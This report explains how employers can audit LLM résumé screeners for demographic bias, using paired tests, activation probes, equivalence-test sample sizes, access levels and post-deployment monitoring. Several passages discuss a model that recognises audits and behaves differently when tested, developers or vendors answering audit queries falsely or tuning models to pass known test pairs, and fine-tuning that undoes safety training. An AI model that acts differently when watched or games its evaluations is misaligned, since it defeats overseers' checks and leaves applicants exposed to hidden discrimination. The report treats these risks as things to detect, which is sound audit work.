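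AI rewriting can also change which applicants reach the top. Pappalardo (2026) simulated this in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, using real résumés and job advertisements from before ChatGPT. After one round of rewriting, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 lost their places. Checks against the originals flagged between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. Removing or replacing that material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in how well the résumés matched the advertisements, but more than a third of the original top five were still displaced. Pappalardo measured the similarity between résumé and advertisement, so a language model that judges candidates directly may react differently. Even so, an employer whose test résumés are several years old should repeat the test with current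 ones.

Commercial products add another source of variation. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that, in tests of two recruitment platforms, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The platforms also scored generic AI-written CVs that lacked obvious information above human-written ones. An employer should therefore test the finished product, including any software around the model, and submit identical CVs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

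### Using an audit to choose between models

A buyer may want to compare several models with a published bias test instead of auditing each one for its intended use. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models to check whether such comparisons are reliable. All the tests examined outputs, but only some were paired tests of decisions. Others, for example, measured the language of reference letters or asked the model whom a pronoun referred to.

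The researchers report that eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two, which ask directly about stereotypes, gave almost no information because most models now answer such questions neutrally. The count of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, and that average is above zero even for unbiased models with random errors. If an unbiased model gave 40 answers that each counted as +1 or −1, the absolute value of its average score would typically be about 0.13. The forced-choice hiring test's score of 0.39 is well above that level, but some of the smaller scores, such as 0.04 for yes-or-no decisions, may be mostly noise.

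To measure agreement about which models were more biased, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's *W*. With *m* tests and *n* models,

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)],

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. *W* is 1 if all the tests put the models in the same order. If the orders are random, it averages 1/*m*, which is 0.125 for eight tests. The actual value was 0.07, equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.06 between pairs of tests. An employer who chose the least biased model on one test would have had no reason to expect it to do well on another.

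Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to find out whether the original ten were too similar to rank. Some tests became more reliable, but their rankings still didn't agree. The researchers infer that the tests probably measure different things. That is plausible, but measurement error could explain much of the disagreement. Even with the extra models, two of the tests had reliabilities of only 0.22 and 0.13. If both measured the same bias, their observed correlation would average only √(0.22 × 0.13) ≈ 0.17.

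The direction of the bias also depended on the kind of test. When models had to choose between equal job candidates, they mostly favoured women, and they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When they wrote freely or interpreted pronouns, they tended to follow traditional stereotypes. A low score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will make hiring decisions, and an employer should compare models on the decision it plans to automate.

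### Whether internal audits carry over better

An internal audit also runs on particular prompts, so it has most of the same problems. The activations for a résumé depend on the company description, the cue and the layout, as the model's answer does. An auditor who averages expertise scores over all occupations can miss opposite shifts in nursing and engineering. Internal measures can also disagree with each other, as Delobelle and colleagues found for earlier models.

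Supporters of internal methods reply that a model's internal representation of race or gender may be more stable than its answers. Karvonen and Marks make this argument for editing activations instead of relying on instructions, since nobody can write an instruction for every situation. Their edit carried over from short artificial scenarios to real résumés, whereas Nguyen and Tan's race directions failed when the profile's layout changed. Both teams judged success by the differences that remained in the models' decisions. The evidence that an internal method generalises therefore comes from paired tests and covers only the conditions in those tests.

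Internal access could be more useful for investigating test recognition. An auditor could look for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes obvious tests from ordinary applications, erase it, and check whether the decision gap grows. A larger gap would suggest that test recognition had been hiding bias. The auditor would still have to show that the direction didn't encode something else, such as whether the candidates were identical.

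Without such a check, recording activations offers little protection. If a model processes applicants differently when it recognises a test, its activations during the test may be as unrepresentative of normal use as its answers.

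## Which audit should guide a deployment decision

The employer must use the results of the two audits to decide whether to deploy, repair or reject the screener. Before running the paired test, it should write down the largest decision gap it would accept, because it could stretch a limit set afterwards to fit the result. Suppose it chooses two percentage points, or 20 lost interviews for every 1,000 applicants in the disfavoured group.

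### Both audits find a difference

If the gap is above the limit and the internal audit finds a related difference, the employer shouldn't deploy the screener as it is. It can switch to another model, change the prompt or edit the activations, then repeat the paired test. The internal finding mainly helps with the repair. If erasing the direction found in the audit doesn't shrink the gap, the employer has to look for another cause.

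Few people would deploy a screener that marks down Black applicants in both audits. People disagree more about gaps that favour women or Black applicants, which many recent models show. Some employers might regard these gaps as a correction for past discrimination, but *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* argues that a screener which systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. US employers have a practical reason to agree, since the definition of disparate treatment doesn't depend on which group gains.

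### Only the paired test finds a difference

The employer should act on the gap here too, because the internal audit may have measured the wrong direction, as Ahsan and Wallace's did with hospital notes, or used too little data.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out how much data a probe needs. Let *s* be the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured in units of the spread within each group. Let *n* be the number of texts, and α the share of texts that contain any sign of group membership. When *s* is small, the lowest share at which the audit can reliably find a difference is about

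α = 2.05 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (*s*√*n*),

where *z*₁ sets the rate of false alarms and *z*₂ the chance of detecting a real difference. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, these are 1.645 and 0.84. If *s* is 1 and one application in ten reveals the applicant's group, the auditor needs about 2,600 applications. With only 100 applications, about half of them would have to reveal it.

Hai and Li tested the theory on six open models. The probes separated the groups almost perfectly when every text contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", but did much worse on mixed text, where most sentences contained no marker. Hai and Li therefore recommend that auditors who find nothing with too little data call the audit "underpowered" rather than call the model "unbiased". Their probes detect demographic information, whose presence in a model isn't a fault in itself, but Hai and Li argue that the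 same reasoning applies to any linear detector.

An employer can repeat the paired test with new résumés and names to check whether the gap was a fluke, as a vendor might claim on the basis of a clean internal audit. If the gap persists, the employer can start from the pairs in which the decision changed and trace the effect back through the model.

### Neither audit finds a difference

This result justifies deployment only if the paired test was large enough to rule out a gap above the limit. An ordinary significance test assumes that the screener is fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this assumption to a legal presumption, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. An employer that wants to clear a model should carry that burden itself. It can do so with an equivalence test, which assumes a gap of at least two points until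 the data show otherwise.

The model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. This is equivalent to running a one-sided test at the 5% level against each limit. If the true gap is zero and the name changes the decision in 10% of pairs, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 2,140.

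The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing a fair model, divided into 10% at each limit. The employer can estimate the share of split pairs from a small pilot. A limit of one point would require about 8,570 pairs. If the model has a true gap of half a point, which this employer would accept, the test needs about 2,800 pairs to give the model the same chance of passing.

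Suppose the employer tests 200 pairs and reports "no significant difference". If 10% of pairs receive different outcomes, that is about 20 pairs. Even if 10 of them favored each group, the 90% interval for the gap would run from −3.7 to +3.7 points, too wide to show that the gap is within the two-point limit. If 14 favored one group and 6 the other, the gap would be four points, twice the limit, and still not significant under McNemar's test. A test of this size has only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a true gap of two points. With 10% of pairs receiving different outcomes, the employer would need at least about 680 pairs for any result to show that the gap is within the limit.

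The formula assumes that each pair is independent. It's tempting to take a few résumés and try many names on each, but a screener that favours the White name on one version of a résumé will often do so on the next version too. If each résumé supplies *m* pairs and the results for the same résumé have a correlation of ρ, the employer has to multiply the number of pairs by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

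| Pairs per résumé | Multiplier | Pairs needed | Different résumés needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| **5** | 1.4 | 3,000 | 600 |
| **10** | 1.9 | 4,070 | 407 |
| **50** | 5.9 | 12,640 | 253 |

Testing more names can't make up for having too few résumés. With the 111 résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, an employer could never get more information than 1,110 independent pairs would provide at this correlation, however many names it tried. With the 12 profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran had for each field, the limit would be 120 pairs. These limits apply to conclusions about résumés in general, and a test can still show precisely how a model treats those particular profiles. Reusing a few names creates the same problem.

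The simplest safeguard is to calculate one average gap for each résumé and test those averages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses about two billion data points, similarly averages the results for each person or other entity before any test, so that the sample size is the number of entities. The employer can also use a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole résumés at random, with all their name pairs.

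Even if a model passes, people who judge systems by outcomes will also want to see selection rates for past applications, and supporters of internal audits will ask which directions in the model's internal representations the auditor measured.

### Only the internal audit finds a difference

The hardest case is when the screener passes the equivalence test but the Black-named copies have lower expertise scores. People give three different answers to it.

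On one view, a biased association isn't discrimination until it changes a decision, so the employer can deploy the screener because no applicant has lost anything. A model trained on human writing will learn which stereotypes people hold, and it needs some of that information to work properly. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that a model has to encode the fact that people associate women with shopping to recognise the stereotype. An employer that rejected every model with such an association would probably have none left. The experiment with Chilean surnames supports this view, since the decisions were nearly equal despite strong associations.

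A finding of "no decision gap" applies only to the decisions the employer tested. If a name lowers scores without changing any answers, applicants with that name could lose interviews once the employer adopts a stricter prompt. The employer can guard against this by recording scores as well as answers. If the scores are also equal, a stricter prompt could create a gap only by changing how the model uses the name.

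A hidden bias is a latent risk. Fuentes and Mueller argue that adversarial prompts or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, could cause it to affect a model's outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. They recommend that auditors fine-tune models themselves to look for dormant problems.

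There is little evidence that this happens with hiring bias. The experiments that Casper and colleagues cite concern harmful content, and a model's refusal to produce it may be easier to undo than even-handed scoring. An employer with access to the model could test for the effect by fine-tuning a copy on its own past hiring decisions and repeating the paired test. If a gap appeared and erasing the expertise direction closed it, the internal audit would have identified a real risk. If erasing it had no effect, the past decisions would be the more likely source of the gap. The risk also matters much more to an employer that plans to retrain the screener every quarter than to one that will keep the same model and prompt.

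**Some awareness of group membership is necessary for fairness.** In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. When they asked the models directly whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt and weapons, alignment reduced agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also asked the models to pair the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative items. An unbiased model would link "black" to the negative item half the time, but alignment increased the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%.

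To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. In the pairing task, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours, while the unaligned version represented them as both colours and races. They suggest that the aligned model did not process the question as one about race, so its training against racial bias had no effect. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a sentence that was clearly about race, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to interpret the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%.

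This is good evidence that making a model more aware of race can sometimes reduce bias, but weaker evidence about résumé screening. If a model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with guilt isn't clearly a judgement about Black people, although Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time. Résumé screeners normally see names, so this kind of blindness to race may seldom arise.

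The result seems to conflict with that of Karvonen and Marks, who reduced bias by removing information about race. The bias may have had a different source in each case. Karvonen and Marks's models represented the applicant's race internally, and this influenced their decisions, whereas the model in the word-pairing task apparently didn't represent race at all. An employer therefore can't assume that either adding or removing racial information will make a screener fairer.

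Wang, Phan and colleagues make a broader case for awareness. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. In one, a clothing shop bans headwear at work, and the model has to say which item the shop could forbid an interviewee to wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

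They scored each model in two ways. *Difference awareness* is the share of correct answers to the questions that call for a distinction. *Contextual awareness* measures whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated the same).

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly does so in 200 of 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that always treated groups identically would have a difference awareness of zero.

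Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on either new measure. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, and some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation began to deny it. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences led models to also make distinctions where they shouldn't.

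These are multiple-choice questions about facts, law and harm, so they don't show how a model would screen applicants. They do show a drawback of removing group information from a system that also answers candidates' questions or handles accommodation requests. They don't justify rating applicants with Black-associated names as less competent, because recognizing that an applicant may need a religious accommodation is different from assuming that the applicant is less able.

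On present evidence, an internal difference alone is too weak a reason to reject a screener that has passed a large paired test at the acceptance rate the employer will use. It is also not a good reason to erase race or gender from the model's representations as a precaution, because the test found no gap to close and the edit could remove useful knowledge or create a gap. But if the difference concerns competence, and steering along the corresponding internal direction can change decisions, the employer has a good reason to test further before deployment.

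### Using the internal audit to aim the paired test

A random sample of résumés may contain few applicants affected by a bias, so the employer can use the internal audit to find them.

1. Make a White-named and a Black-named copy of each of several thousand résumés, and measure how far the name shifts the activations along the suspected direction.
2. Rank the résumés by how likely the shift is to change the answer. A large shift matters most if the decision is sensitive to that direction and the score is close to the threshold.
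3. Run a paired test on the highest-ranked résumés, and another on a random sample. Use new names, because some résumés will have ranked highly only through a quirk of the original names.
4. Erase the direction and repeat both tests. As a control, erase a random direction instead.
5. Check that the edited model still selects suitable applicants and hasn't developed a new gap.

Suppose the employer ranks 10,000 résumés and tests the top 500. The screener favours the White-named copy in 45 pairs and the Black-named copy in 10, a gap of seven points. If the other 9,500 résumés have no gap, the gap over the whole pool is 0.35 points, well within the limit. A screener can therefore pass a large random test and still have a large gap within one group of résumés. The employer should look at what the résumés in that group have in common, which might be a lack of detail or a change of career.

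Suppose the counts become 14 and 11 after the employer erases the expertise direction, but stay at 44 and 12 after it erases a random direction. Then the expertise direction, or something closely tied to it, accounted for most of the bias. If erasing the expertise direction had hardly changed the counts, the ranking would still have revealed a real problem, but erasing this direction would not fix it.

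If the targeted test finds no gap, that is stronger evidence of fairness than finding none in a random sample of the same size, because the employer has looked where a gap was most likely. The evidence covers only the direction used for the ranking. The employer can also rank prompts the same way, for instance by checking which company descriptions produce the largest shifts.

Karvonen and Marks found their gaps by making the prompts more realistic, so their results don't show whether ranking résumés by internal shifts would find gaps more efficiently. An employer could test this by comparing the gap among the top-ranked résumés with the gap in the random sample.

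### What each level of access allows

The combined procedure requires access to the model's activations, and many employers rent a model that they can reach only through an interface.

| Access | What the employer can do | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Interface, answers only** | Run paired tests, repeat prompts to measure random variation, vary the context | Differences too small to change an answer, and anything internal |
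| **Interface with probabilities for Yes and No** | Also measure score gaps and find résumés near the threshold | Which internal direction carries a gap |
| **Developer's help** | Ask the developer to run agreed internal measurements, edits or fine-tuning | Whatever the developer declines to run |
| **Open weights** | Run every test described here | How the developer chose the training data, unless it has published them |

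Casper and colleagues argue that interface (or "black-box") access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and a system may pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the problem. With internal access, they argue, an auditor could show that a model's activations contain no trace of a given characteristic, which would be stronger evidence than any number of unbiased answers. Such evidence is seldom available for a résumé screener, because a model that reads names nearly always encodes something about them.

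Developers worry that outsiders with internal access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this risk. A developer could run the auditor's code on its own servers and return only the results, or let the auditor prepare the tests on a mock version of the model. It could also admit auditors to a secure site, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors, and have them sign confidentiality agreements.

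Cen and Alur reply that auditors should have at least interface access, with more added when an audit requires it. Testing through the interface gives evidence about the finished system that applicants will face, whereas training data or source code could produce many different models. An interface test also works on any model, so an employer can use it to compare vendors and reuse it after an upgrade. Cen and Alur accept that such a test can't establish a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

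In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much internal access helps. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model it could access. In the first task, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups in small classifiers' average predictions. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while adding access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. An employer can make thousands of queries, so internal access may improve its estimate of a decision gap even less. The classifiers had just five inputs, though, and the result may not carry over exactly to language models.

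Internal access mattered much more in another task, where auditors had to catch a dishonest developer. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, and they improved as they saw more of the model. This qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that repeated queries are guaranteed to show how an AI system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the developer returns the real answers. An employer without internal access can reduce the risk by testing through the same account and product that will screen its applicants.

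Partial access may be enough for some purposes. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models, 100 transcripts with activations from one layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts with text alone. But even with all the available layers and data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. An internal bias detector that works on one set of applications could similarly fail on another.

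An interface may also allow a more efficient search for bias. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method that uses earlier answers to choose the next queries and looks for regions where groups fare differently. Its "bias probes" compare outputs and don't read activations. The method can tolerate some false answers from a model owner who is trying to hide bias. It applies to models with numerical inputs, so auditors would have to adapt it for résumés.

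Developers decide how much of a model outsiders can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors of the most advanced models often get only interface access, and that access to internals is very limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, with full internal access for cases such as when a model's release depends on the evaluation. That proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, and a company buying a résumé screener has less bargaining power than a specialist safety evaluator. The company can still ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model, probabilities for Yes and No, and notice of any change. If it needs internal access to make its decision, it can choose an open model.

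### When to repeat the audits, and what to monitor

Every new model version should get a new paired test, because the direction of racial bias can differ between model generations, as it did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Further training should also prompt a new test, even if the model keeps its name, because it can change hiring choices, as alignment training did in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. An employer that uses an internal edit has to recalculate the directions used in the edit for the new model, because the old ones may no longer represent the same concepts.

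The employer should also repeat the test when it changes the prompt, the résumé format, the kind of job or the share of applicants it accepts. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing in one question format does not show that a model would pass in another, so a switch from yes-or-no answers to rankings needs its own test. Some hosted models may change without notice, which is also a reason to test on a schedule. Most of the laws that Cen and Alur surveyed in 2024 require a new assessment at regular intervals, after a significant change, or both.

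After a small change, the employer can do a quick check by running the same pairs through the old and new versions of the model and comparing the answers. It should also keep some pairs that the vendor has never seen, in case the vendor has adjusted the model to pass the familiar ones.

Monitoring after deployment adds evidence about real applicants. The employer can compare selection rates by group and continue the paired test. For a random sample of real applications, the employer makes two extra copies with different names, runs both through the screener and records the answers without using them in hiring decisions. This tests the real prompt on current applications, including those that candidates wrote with AI. At 100 sampled applications a week, the employer would reach 2,140 pairs in about five months. It would need a lawful basis for using applicants' data this way.

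Frequent checks produce false alarms. If an employer runs a separate test on a fair screener every month at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The employer can use a stricter threshold for the monthly checks and confirm any alarm with a new sample before changing the system.

An employer with access to activations can also track the average expertise score and how much it varies. A sudden change might mean that applicants are writing differently or that the software has changed how it formats résumés. It would be a reason to repeat the paired test before many more people apply, though it wouldn't show that the screener had become unfair.
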